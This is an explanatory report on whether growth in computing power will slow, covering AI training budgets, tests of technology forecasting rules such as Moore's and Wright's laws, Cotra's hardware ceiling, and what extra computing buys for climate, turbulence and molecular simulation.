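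That reserve won't last long. If AI's use of advanced logic grew 1.65-fold a year and total output stayed level, AI's share would pass half in about three years, around 2028. Output is growing, so this would happen somewhat later, but further growth in AI's use would then require new factories, which take four to five years to build.

### The case for a slowdown after 2028

According to the forum essay *Slowdown After 2028*, the speed of the largest AI training systems grew about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Performance per dollar improved only about 1.4-fold a year, so most of the growth came from larger budgets. A leading system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. At that pace, a leading system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which the essay calls barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which it rules out unless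 AI has become a transformative commercial success.

If budgets stopped growing in 2028, the speed of training systems would then grow only 1.4-fold a year. It would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold gain would take 22 years, until 2050.

Readers of the essay offered two reasons to expect a milder slowdown. The first was that Nvidia's large profit margins could shrink, making data centers cheaper. The author replied that removing even 60% of the cost would shorten the 22 years by less than three, and that this would be a one-time reduction. The second was that factories could keep increasing output after budgets stopped growing, if chips became cheaper to buy. If chip production grew 1.3-fold a year and chips improved 1.2-fold, computing power would grow 1.56-fold a year, still less than half the earlier growth rate, and the same gain would take 17 years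 instead of 22.

SpaceX's AI division built Colossus 1 in 122 days, while a data center of that size usually takes up to two years. If others built that fast, investors would learn sooner whether their money had paid off, but they would still have to find the money for the next site.

The strongest reply is that higher revenue could lift the limit on budgets. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had climbed above $47 billion, roughly five times its level five months earlier, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Together that is less than a tenth of the roughly $1 trillion a year going into AI infrastructure, though cloud companies also earn money from other customers. Epoch AI expects that once the leading AI developers have absorbed the spare capacity, quadrupling their computing power every year would require capital spending to more than double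 every year. That would be possible only if AI made the whole economy grow dramatically faster. In the calculation of GDP shares, even doubling economic growth to 10% delayed the limit by less than half a year.

Google and SpaceX have proposed data centers in orbit, where solar panels get almost constant sunlight and need no grid connection. Computers in space can lose heat only by radiating it. A surface at room temperature gives off about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so a 1 GW data center would need at least a square kilometre of two-sided radiators. Orbit also does little to reduce the largest expense, computing hardware, which Epoch AI estimates at $30 billion of the roughly $44 billion a data center costs per gigawatt of server power. Even if land, buildings, power equipment and cooling were free, the total would fall by less than a third, before adding launch costs.

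AI could also speed up hardware production by designing better chips, finding new manufacturing methods or controlling robots that build factories. To replace growth in spending completely, it would have to make price-performance double every nine months instead of every 1.7 years. This seems possible in principle under Bloom and colleagues' equation, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of researchers, because AI could supply many more of them. But their baseline doesn't account for duplicated work, and research is only one of the inputs. Much of the five to seven years that TSMC needs for a new manufacturing process goes into building, testing and adjusting equipment.

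Chip design will probably benefit from AI first, because a better design can use an existing factory. Google already uses machine learning to lay out parts of its TPUs. Building factories faster would require many capable robots, a possibility Epoch AI calls very speculative. For AI to prevent a slowdown around 2030, much of the new factory capacity would have to be under construction by about 2026, before AI could do much to speed it up.

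## How well forecasts of computing power have done

Forecasters disagree about whether growth will slow around 2030, but both sides extend measured growth rates into the future. Researchers can measure the usual error in such forecasts by making them from old data and comparing them with what happened next. Simple trends have done well in these tests, but the tests provide much better evidence about growth rates than about limits on computing power.

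### Tests on 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested forecasting rules on 62 technologies, from transistors and memory chips to beer and aluminum, with 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each. They fitted each rule to the data up to some past year, predicted the costs of later years and recorded the errors.

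In the general form of Moore's law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage every year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. A third rule ties cost to yearly production instead of the running total. The other three are a delayed version of Wright's law and two combinations of these rules.

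Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but those from Moore's law were almost as good. Nordhaus had proposed a combination of the two, which fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. The choice of rule mattered little, because errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

Moore's and Wright's laws forecast about equally well because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows as e^(gt) and cost falls as (cumulative production)^(−w), then cost falls exponentially over time, as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

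Moore's law and Wright's law would give different forecasts if production stopped growing exponentially, which could happen when buyers can no longer increase their spending on chips so fast. Recently the capacity of AI chips sold has grown 2.5-fold a year, and price-performance has improved by 49% a year. If experience in making AI chips caused all of that improvement, each doubling of the total capacity ever made cut the price of computing by 26%. If spending grew only 5% a year, price-performance would still improve by 49% a year under Moore's law. Under Wright's law, slower growth in production would slow the fall in prices, which would slow production growth further, until price-performance improved by only about 4% a year.

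That 4% is an extreme case, because AI chips also benefit from experience with phone and PC chips. But Nagy and colleagues could not tell which law would hold if production stopped growing, because that rarely happened in their data. Their test also slightly favored Wright's law, because it used actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

### How errors grow with the horizon

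Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how uncertain a trend forecast should be. They treated progress as a random walk with drift:

**y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)**

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock of typical size K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so after an unusually good year, progress continues from the new, lower cost instead of returning to the old trend line. A forecaster should therefore start from the latest cost and apply the average rate.

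If that average comes from m yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

**K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)**

The fraction allows for uncertainty about K and is close to 1 for long records. The term τ represents the shocks, which add up year by year. The term τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated rate, which repeats every year. Once the horizon is longer than the record, the error in the rate matters more than the shocks.

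Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, made up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the forecast horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size because good years tended to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this.

Their data on the cost of a transistor cover 38 years, or 37 yearly changes. The cost fell at a continuous rate of 50% a year, so it halved every 1.4 years, and K was 0.24. With the correction, the model gives these forecasts:

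| Years ahead | Forecast fall in cost | Typical error (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12-fold | factor of 2.1 |
| 10 | 150-fold | factor of 3.2 |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | factor of 6.1 |

For the 20-year forecast, τ + τ²/m is 20 + 400/37, or 30.8. Multiplying its square root by 0.24 gives 1.33, and the correction raises this to 1.81. The typical error is therefore a factor of e^1.81, or about 6.1. The 95% range is a 600-fold to 800,000-fold fall in cost.

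That range is wide, but a factor of 6.1 equals only 3.6 years of progress at the average rate. A trend forecast can therefore be far off about the level reached by a given date and still be fairly accurate about when a given level will be reached. Memory chips had larger shocks, so the same calculation gives a typical error of a factor of 18. Errors are also larger when the record is short. With only five yearly changes, the 20-year error for transistors would exceed a factor of 20, and any long forecast based on AI chip sales since 2022 has the same problem.

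These tests probably make trends look more reliable than they are. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies whose costs did not clearly fall over the whole record, such as nuclear power, which became more expensive. Forecasters at the time would not have known to exclude them. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead also tended to be slightly too optimistic, though few records were long enough to check this. The model sets no limit on progress, so it allows for a sudden end to progress only to the extent that this happened in the sample.

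### Moore's two forecasts

Moore's 1965 forecast of ten yearly doublings was almost exactly right by his own count in 1975. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) found that the number of transistors on Fairchild and Intel chips at first doubled every 14 months. That gives 380-fold growth over ten years instead of 1,000-fold, so even on this count Moore was off by less than a factor of three. A ten-year forecast made in 1964 by Patrick Haggerty of the chipmaker Texas Instruments was far less accurate, greatly underestimating the production of logic gates.

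In 1975 Moore forecast a doubling every two years. Burg and Ausubel found a doubling time of 25 months for the later part of their data, which end in 2013. Over the 38 years from 1975 to 2013, a difference of one month in doubling time compounds to a factor of only 1.7.

Moore seems to have been right partly because two errors mostly cancelled out. His forecast assumed that chip area would keep doubling every 3.7 years, but Burg and Ausubel found that it doubled only every 8.3 years on average. Most of the difference was made up by the number of transistors per square millimetre, which doubled every 2.75 years, slightly faster than finer lines alone had achieved before 1975.

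Chipmakers also helped make the forecast come true. According to *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on the computing needs of genetics, the industry used Moore's law to plan its research and development. A forecast is more likely to come true if companies adopt it as a target, so Moore's record is not a fair guide to the accuracy of trend forecasts in general.

### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

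Kurzweil expected the price-performance of computing to follow a double exponential, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* fits such a curve to data since 1900 and gets a doubling time of about 0.93 years around 2023. The essay reports that machines from 1995 to 2023 essentially stayed on the trend.

Whether Kurzweil's curve matches the record depends on the dataset. In one long price series that AI Impacts examined, computing became ten times cheaper about every three years from 1997, close to Kurzweil's rate. But between 2011 and 2017, the price of computing on the cheapest hardware fell at a rate that would take 10 to 16 years to produce a tenfold drop, which means computing per dollar doubled every three to five years. The long series probably falls faster because it switches from one kind of machine to another,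 and each switch adds a price drop that buyers who stay with one kind don't get.

Data since 2023 provide a small test of Kurzweil's forecast. Doubling every 0.93 years would have increased the computing power a dollar buys ninefold in three years. For AI chips, it has grown 49% a year, or 3.3-fold over three years. It came close to the predicted pace only in 2025, when it rose 91%. Kurzweil was right that computing would keep getting much cheaper, but recent progress has not accelerated as he forecast.

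### Announcements that Moore's law would end

Burg and Ausubel cite researchers who expected Moore's law to fail for silicon chips around 2020. The forum essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* quotes a Wikipedia passage stating that most forecasters, including Moore, expected the law to end by about 2025. It adds that Intel's chief executive said in 2015 that the company's pace was closer to two and a half years than two. That year's industry roadmap projected that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021.

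Transistors kept shrinking after 2021, but the other forecasts look accurate if Moore's law means that transistor density doubles every two years. The density of TSMC's best process rose only 1.7-fold between 2020 and 2025, a doubling every six to seven years. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU of 2024 has 2.6 times as many transistors as its H100 of 2022, which is more than Moore's law would require, but only because Blackwell joins two pieces of silicon.

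If these announcements had been forecasts of computing power, they would have been badly wrong. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, the year Moore's law was supposed to end. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* infers from the end of Moore's law that processing power will not grow fast once it matches the human brain. This follows only if specialised designs, larger packages and higher spending cannot substitute for denser transistors, and for the past decade they have more than done so. Some of these substitutes will run out too, but when they do depends little on transistor density. The 2022 projection of a ceiling for GPUs was mistaken in a similar way, because it largely left out packaging and specialisation.

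### One S-curve after another

People who expect exponential growth to continue often argue that a long exponential is made up of many S-curves, because companies switch to a newer technology as the old one matures. *The real cost of sequencing* describes long-term trends in computing as the sum of many S-curves.

S-curves add up to an exponential only under certain conditions. Suppose each technology follows a logistic curve with a ceiling ten times as high as the previous one, and each arrives 6.6 years after its predecessor. The total then grows tenfold every 6.6 years, or doubles about every two years. The doubling time rises to about four years if new technologies arrive half as often, or if they arrive on schedule but each ceiling is only three times as high as the last. If no successor arrives, growth stops at the latest ceiling. Anyone who forecasts exponential growth from S-curves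 therefore has to explain why future technologies will arrive as often as past ones and raise the ceiling by as much.

Burg and Ausubel found six S-curves in the transistor density of the best Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. In each, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly grew for at least three. They connected the curves with inventions such as the planar transistor, which Fairchild developed in 1959, and the use of deep-ultraviolet light to print circuits in the 1990s. Six S-curves also fitted the data better than two joined exponentials on a score that penalises extra parameters.

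The better fit does not show that the method can predict the next wave. Each wave has three adjustable numbers, so six waves have 18, fitted to at most 55 yearly points. An analyst can also add another wave whenever growth resumes. The last wave levels off at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly where the data end. Nine years later, Nvidia's H100 had about 100 million. TSMC makes that chip, so it doesn't belong to the same series, but it shows that the fitted ceiling was a poor guide to what the industry could do.

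Burg and Ausubel fitted another S-curve through the midpoints of the six waves and concluded that transistor density might level off after one or possibly two more. In 2021 they thought the next wave was due and that demand for AI might pay for it. If each wave brings a tenfold increase, the rise in density up to the H100 already amounts to one, and a second would end near a billion transistors per square millimetre. This is close to imec's plan, which implies roughly 750 million by 2038. But six midpoints are very few for estimating a ceiling, and whether there are one or two more waves changes the estimate tenfold. Burg and Ausubel called this extrapolation speculative.

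The succession of S-curves therefore mainly describes the past. It gives good reason to doubt claims that the limit of one technology is the limit of computing, but a prediction about the next technology has to be based on evidence about that technology, such as working prototypes and their costs.

### Cotra's ceiling

Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy published a draft report in 2020 on when AI developers might be able to afford the computing needed for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI's summary, the report's forecast to the end of the century has the price of computing halving about every 2.5 years and levelling off after a millionfold improvement. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay on forecasting hardware, notes that the price levels off by 2100 and that a millionfold improvement is half as many orders of magnitude as computing achieved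 between the 1960s and the 2020s.

Cotra used a logistic curve. The table compares the standard logistic with an exponential, starting both in 2025.

| Year | Gain in FLOP per dollar, exponential | Gain with a millionfold ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 2075 | 1.05 million | 512,000 |
| 2100 | 1.07 billion | 999,000 |

The ceiling makes almost no difference to the forecast of computing power before the 2060s, so it hardly affected the report's best-known conclusion, a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. By 2100, however, the ceiling determines the forecast and makes a thousandfold difference to it.

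Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists Cotra's reasons for the growth rate. Prices had recently been falling more slowly, probably because of diminishing returns. But the older, faster trend had lasted through several changes of technology, so Cotra thought it seemed wrong to extend the short recent trend for much longer than the old one had lasted. Cotra also expected a one-time gain from chips designed for AI, and later gains from technologies such as optical computing or three-dimensional circuits.

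*Transformative AI and Compute* breaks a 144-fold gain over about 20 years into five factors (3 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2). More efficient transistors contribute a factor of three, and chip designs suited to AI contribute six. The three factors of two come from cheaper production. As progress slows, chipmakers can spread research costs over more chips and sell each design for longer, and larger production runs lower costs further. On this view, computing can keep getting cheaper for a while after chips stop improving, though these savings are also limited.

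Cotra's hardware forecasts were rough judgments. She called them the least robust numbers in her draft report on AI timelines, and she trusted the ones for years after 2040 less. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that she spent relatively little time on them.

### How the forecast compares with data since

Cotra revised the starting point within two years, mostly to correct errors about conditions at the time rather than about the future. The 2020 version began at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, and the 2022 update began at 3.8 × 10¹⁸. Nvidia's A100 was two to three times as powerful as the chip Cotra had based the estimate on, large companies paid a third to a half of the public rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's rated speed instead of a third. These corrections raised the estimate almost tenfold, equivalent to eight years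 of progress at the forecast rate.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Their median forecast for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, with a doubling every 4.1 years until 2050. By 2023 Epoch AI's estimate of the actual figure was already higher than both this forecast and Cotra's updated forecast for 2025, though Cotra's was closer. Part of the gap arose because the superforecasters had to predict retail prices, without the discounts that large buyers get. Some also relied on old data, so they predicted that computing would cost more in the future than it already did.

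The superforecasters did badly on spending too. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but by 2023 a run had already cost more than that. Many had taken the current cost and added a modest increase. Farmer and Lafond's results suggest that it would be better to apply the measured growth rate to the latest figure.

Cotra's forecast that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years has held up well so far. That rate means price-performance improves by 32% a year, and both Epoch AI and Del Sozzo and colleagues found about 30% for 32-bit arithmetic over the longer run. AI chips have improved faster since 2023, but three years is a short record. In 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that Cotra had also been close on spending. Cotra's large error was to assume that better algorithms would cut the computing needed to train AI far more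 slowly than they did.

The ceiling in Cotra's forecast can't yet be checked against data, because it would begin to show only in the 2060s, but physical limits allow a partial check. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, if chips were free and ran at the efficiency limit of CMOS, computing would be about 2,300 times cheaper than on an H100. Cotra's curve would reach that price in the early 2050s, and computing would then become about 400 times cheaper still. So the forecast depends on another technology replacing CMOS or on electricity becoming far cheaper.

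*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* discusses the objection that Cotra's whole model simply assumes Moore's law will continue. The reply is that continued progress in chips was one of several background assumptions, and that the most important AI systems may arrive before that assumption fails. This is a reasonable defense of a forecast about AI, but it doesn't help predict how much computing power people will have in 2100.

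### Later models with and without a ceiling

Since 2025 forecasters have paid less attention to hardware ceilings, mostly because their forecasts cover fewer years. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's newer growth rates into a model that Tom Davidson had developed from Cotra's, and the date for human-level AI moved to 2030. A ceiling decades away does not affect so short a forecast. *Slowdown After 2028* does include a limit, but on budgets rather than chips.

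Another forecast, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), starts from the growth of training compute for leading AI models, about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Ten more years at that rate would multiply training compute by 3.4 million. If price-performance improved 1.49-fold a year, it would account for a factor of only 54. The remaining factor of about 63,000 would have to come from larger budgets, longer training runs or a larger share of existing chips. These could not grow that much, so the trend cannot continue for another ten years, even though it has fit well for 15.

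The growth rate of training compute is also uncertain. For 2022 to 2024 alone, the 90% range is 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. Over five years, the low end gives an eightfold increase and the high end more than 200,000-fold, so a forecast depends more on the rate chosen than on any plausible hardware ceiling.

Ord examines equations with no ceiling, in which AI helps to improve AI. In the simplest one, the rate of progress is proportional to current ability raised to a power. If the power is greater than 1, the result is a hyperbola, like the curves fitted to the historical records. Earlier, computer scientists including Moravec used similar equations to model AI that speeds up Moore's law. Ord thinks such a curve could describe progress well over many orders of magnitude before some limit stops it.

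Ord's main point is that these equations usually leave out the time each round of improvement takes. If every round lasts at least a year, at most ten fit into ten years, so growth stays finite however large each improvement is. Growth can become infinite only if the length of the rounds approaches zero. Rounds of chip improvement are long because each new manufacturing process takes years to develop.

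## What more computing power does for science and engineering

How much a slowdown in computing would matter depends on what people gain from faster machines. Scientists and engineers have usually needed exponential growth in computing power to improve their results steadily.

### Steady gains from exponential growth

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured the effect of computing power in five fields. They studied chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and Go programs from 1990 onwards. For weather, they used errors in temperature forecasts by the American agency NOAA, and for oil, the success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells. For proteins, they used data from CASP, a regular contest in which researchers predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence.

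For each field, a straight line was fitted to the results against the base-10 logarithm of computing power. The slope is the gain from ten times as much computing power.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained | Yearly growth in computing used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 38% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 95% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 0.33°F smaller error | 94% | 51% |
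| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 70% |

Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80% of the points in their games. Chess also shows why the gains come so slowly. If each player has ten options per turn, a program must evaluate 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead. Each further move multiplies the number of positions by ten, so a machine that is ten times as fast can look only one move further ahead.

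The error in NOAA's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. At 0.33°F per tenfold increase in computing power, that drop corresponds to about 300 million times as much computing power. If computing power doubles every two years, the error falls by 0.33°F every 6.6 years. If it doubled only every seven years, the pace imec plans for transistor density, the same reduction would take 23 years.

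The straight line can't continue forever, since nine more tenfold increases in computing power would bring the error to zero. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, in which each tenfold increase cuts the error by about 8%, so the error never reaches zero. The power law fits the weather data almost as well as the straight line.

### How much of the improvement computing caused

Any two quantities that rise steadily will look closely related, so a high share of "variation explained" doesn't establish a cause. Computing power rose for decades, but so did the quality of algorithms and, in weather forecasting, the number of satellites.

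Thompson and colleagues base their claim that more computing power causes better results mainly on experiments within each field. NOAA, for example, can test whether a computer twice as fast would improve a forecast by letting the forecast run for two hours instead of the usual limit of one. They also argue that organisations would hardly have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on larger computers without a benefit. In an appendix, they compare changes in computing power between successive observations with changes in results, which removes the upward trend that the two share.

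| Field | Gain from ten times the computing, using changes only | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 93 Elo points | 3% |
| Go | 209 Elo points | 24% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 0.21°F | 37% |
| Weather, 7 days ahead | 0.17°F | 3% |
| Protein folding | 7.5 points | 95% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 22 percentage points | 18% |

The estimated gains are usually smaller in this test, and computing power explains far less of the variation. The effect on forecasts four to seven days ahead could be due to chance, and the evidence for chess is weak. The result is strongest for protein folding, but it is based on only four changes between five programs. The test is harsh because it counts only immediate gains, and programmers need time to exploit a new machine.

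Evidence from chess suggests that both faster hardware and better algorithms improve performance. When IBM's engineers were planning Deep Blue, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, they estimated that each tenfold increase in speed would add 200 Elo points, close to Thompson and colleagues' figure of 242. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions per second, but a later study cited by Thompson and colleagues found that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 PC.

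The Rosetta@home project ran its protein-folding program with different amounts of computing. On the hardest proteins, ten times as much computing raised the score by only 0.3 points out of 100, according to the regression table (the text gives 3%). Across different programs, ten times as much computing went with a gain of 6.7 points, about twenty times as large. Most of that larger gain probably came from better methods, such as the neural networks of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, though these also needed a lot of computing.

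The oil estimate is the least reliable. Thompson and colleagues had to drop three of their four companies because the data were poor or scarce. They estimated that BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year if its computing power had stayed constant, as the easiest sites ran out, and that growth in computing added about 10 points a year. Together these imply a net fall of 80 points in 20 years, which is implausible. The regression probably can't separate two trends that both ran steadily over the same period.

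More computing power does cause better results, but its own share of the improvement may be well below the 49% to 94% in the first table. Thompson and colleagues include in those percentages the effect of new algorithms that programmers needed to use larger machines.

### The cost of a finer grid

For physical simulations, it is possible to calculate what a given amount of computing buys. Weather, climate and aircraft simulations divide space into a grid of cells and work out, step by step, how conditions in each cell change. Halving the spacing in all three dimensions gives 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, times as many cells. The time step usually has to be half as long too, because many methods become unstable if air can cross more than about one cell in a step. So

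**8 times the cells × 2 times the steps = 16 times the operations**

A sixteenfold increase in computing power takes four doublings, or eight years if computing power doubles every two years. It would take about three years if computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI chip capacity recently have.

Scientists are unlikely to get the faster rate of growth, because many of their simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, which has sped up more slowly. Halving a simulation's grid spacing takes about sixteen times as much computing if the simulated period stays the same. If the combined speed of the TOP500 supercomputers keeps growing at its recent 31% a year, a sixteenfold gain will take about ten years. Yeung (2021) noted in a talk on turbulence, *Extreme Events and Extreme Computing*, that each new machine is usually no more than ten times as powerful as the last. Researchers who halve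 the grid spacing on every new machine therefore have to simulate shorter and shorter periods.

Adding chips solves only part of the problem. With eight times as many chips, each chip has the same number of cells to update as before, so each step takes about as long. But there are twice as many steps, and each depends on the one before, so the run takes about twice as long. To finish in the same time, researchers need faster chips or fewer cells on each chip. Adding chips therefore helps more with large grids and many simultaneous runs than with long runs.

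Not all simulations need 64-bit numbers. In *Accelerating large-eddy simulations of clouds with Tensor Processing Units* (2023), Chammas, Wang and colleagues simulated low clouds on Google's AI chips, which work in 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic. The simulated clouds matched aircraft observations, though the researchers warn that low precision can make fluids difficult to simulate.

### Kilometre-scale climate models

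Global climate models of the late 2010s typically divided the atmosphere into cells 50 to 100 km wide. Storm clouds are much smaller, so modellers estimate their combined effect with simplified formulas called parameterisations. With cells narrower than about 5 km, a model can simulate large storms directly.

In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) simulated the atmosphere, ocean, land and carbon cycle together on a 1.25 km grid. The model tracks almost a trillion values. In a test covering three simulated hours, it ran at a speed of 146 simulated days per day of computing on 20,480 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, most of the German supercomputer JUPITER. A century at that speed would take about eight months. Klocke and colleagues consider century-long studies practical at about 3,000 simulated days per day, roughly 20 times as fast.

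A larger machine alone would not provide the twentyfold gain. Ten times as many chips made the model only 4.5 times as fast. In tests with a 10 km grid, chips were underused when each had only about 10,800 columns of air to calculate. The 1.25 km grid has 336 million columns, so its chips would reach that point at about 31,000, not many more than JUPITER has. Most of the gain would have to come from better software or faster chips, and above all from faster memory, because the model spends more time moving data than calculating. Memory bandwidth on Nvidia's fastest chips has doubled every 2.7 years, and a twentyfold gain at that rate would take about 12 years.

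Simplifying the problem can make long simulations possible much sooner. In *Global kilometer-scale climate simulations*, Saint-Martin, Geoffroy and Dayon (2026) simulated 124 years of the global atmosphere at 2.6 km resolution, using only about 2% of a year's computing at Météo-France, the French weather service. Their model can take unusually long time steps, and it uses sea temperatures from another model instead of simulating the ocean. Because they had those temperatures in advance, they could split the period into four parts and run each independently. A run that also simulates the ocean can't be split this way, because the state of the ocean in 2050 depends on the decades before it.

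Even a 1 km grid is too coarse for the low clouds that help control how much sunlight the Earth absorbs. According to Chammas and colleagues, a 4% change in the area covered by stratocumulus, one type of low cloud, can affect surface temperature about as much as doubling or halving the carbon dioxide in the air. *Earth Virtualization Engines* (2023) describes a 100 m grid as another significant step because it would represent shallow clouds better.

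Narrowing the cells from 1.25 km to 100 m makes them 12.5 times narrower. If the number of vertical layers stays the same, the computing required grows as the cube of 12.5, or about 2,000-fold. If the layers get thinner in proportion, it grows as the fourth power, or about 24,000-fold. *Towards Specialized Supercomputers for Climate Sciences* (2024) gives a range consistent with this scaling, 8 to 16 times the computing for each halving of cell width.

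Schneider, Leung and Wills (2024) argue in *Optimizing climate models with process knowledge, resolution, and artificial intelligence* that finer grids alone are an inefficient way to improve climate models. Shrinking grid cells from 15 km to 1.5 km takes 1,000 times as much computation and raises the share of the energy in vertical air motion that a model simulates directly from 7% to 43%. The kilometre-scale models they examined still produced too much rain over parts of the tropical oceans, as coarse models do. They would rather use cells of about 10 km and run the model hundreds or thousands of times to calibrate its formulas and measure uncertainty.

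The French simulation weakens this objection somewhat. Saint-Martin and colleagues compared it with 40 coarser models and found that its errors were among the smallest, so it now seems feasible to calibrate a kilometre-scale model. But the comparison favors their model, because they chose the sea temperatures that gave the most realistic climate in earlier tests.

### Turbulence and aircraft

In a turbulent flow, large swirls break up into smaller ones until friction turns their motion into heat. A direct simulation calculates swirls of every size. The size of the smallest swirls depends on the Reynolds number, which rises with the speed of the flow and the size of the object and falls with the fluid's viscosity.

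Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier simulations test turbulence theories at record 35 trillion grid points* describes a record direct simulation of turbulence on the supercomputer Frontier, which used a cube with 32,768 grid points along each side, or 35 trillion in all. Halving the grid spacing would take 281 trillion points and 16 times the computing. insideHPC's *Oak Ridge Reports Largest CFD Simulation Achieved on Frontier* (2025) reports a simulation of exhaust from 1,500 rocket engines with over 100 trillion points. Rocket exhaust is a compressible flow, a different kind of problem, so this simulation doesn't simply extend the first record.

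The hardest part of the airflow around an aircraft to simulate is the thin layer next to the surface, where the swirls are tiny. Engineers often use large-eddy simulation, which calculates the large swirls and estimates the effect of the small ones. The version that needs the least computing, called wall-modelled, also estimates most of what happens close to the surface. *HiLiftAeroML* (2026) describes 1,851 of these wall-modelled simulations of an aircraft in a high-lift configuration, which is used for take-off and landing. The average case took 432 GPU-hours, or 13.5 hours on 32 Nvidia GPUs, so engineers can already compare many cases this way.

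The computation needed for a direct simulation rises much faster with the Reynolds number than that needed for a wall-modelled large-eddy simulation. Yang and Griffin (2020), in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*, estimated that it grows as the Reynolds number to the power 2.91 for direct simulation and 1.14 for the wall-modelled version. Increasing the Reynolds number tenfold therefore requires about 800 times as much computation for direct simulation and 14 times as much for the wall-modelled version.

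Yang and Griffin also compared direct simulation with a more detailed large-eddy simulation that does calculate the swirls near the surface. Direct simulation needs about 100 times as many grid points, which they equate to about 13 years of growth in computing power, if it doubles every two years. By their formulas, its time steps must also be about eight times shorter, which would add six years.

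For air flowing over a smooth plate at a Reynolds number of 10 million, Yang and Griffin's formulas imply that direct simulation takes roughly 100,000 times as much computing as wall-modelled simulation. The factor would be larger for an airliner in flight, which has a higher Reynolds number and a more complicated shape.

### Molecules

Molecular simulations often have fewer parts to calculate but need a huge number of steps. Atoms vibrate so quickly that one step can usually cover only about two femtoseconds, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. Simulating a millisecond of a protein's motion therefore takes about 500 billion steps, which have to be calculated one after another. In 2010, the company D. E. Shaw Research simulated a millisecond of a small protein's motion on a computer built for the purpose, and single continuous runs are still mostly limited to milliseconds. Some biological processes take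 a second or more, which would require at least 1,000 times as many steps as a millisecond does.

Extra machines help little with one long simulation of a protein, because a protein has too few atoms to divide among them all. Folding@home uses about 100,000 processors around the world to run many short simulations instead of one long one.

Calculating forces more accurately also takes more computing power. Most long simulations use simplified formulas for the forces between atoms. Chemists can derive these forces from quantum mechanics, but the work required by coupled cluster, a standard high-accuracy method, grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size. Doubling the size multiplies the work by 128, which equals 14 years of growth in computing power if it doubles every two years.

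The table shows how long growth in computing power would take to reach each of the goals above.

| Goal | Factor needed | Years, doubling every two years | Years, growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical century-long climate runs at 1.25 km | 20 | 9 | 3 |
| Global climate model with a 100 m grid, at today's speed | 2,000–24,000 | 22–29 | 8–11 |
| Half the grid spacing of the record turbulence simulation | 16 | 8 | 3 |
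| Direct instead of wall-modelled simulation of air over a plate | 100,000 | 33 | 13 |
| A second of a protein's motion instead of a millisecond | 1,000 | 20 | 8 |

The first and last goals require single runs to get faster, so the years for those goals apply only if the growth comes from faster machines and not just from more machines.

### Learned models in place of simulation

Neural networks can now do some of this work with far less computing. They learn patterns from many examples of how a system behaves, then predict new cases without solving the underlying equations. If they replaced simulation, slow growth in 64-bit computing would matter much less.

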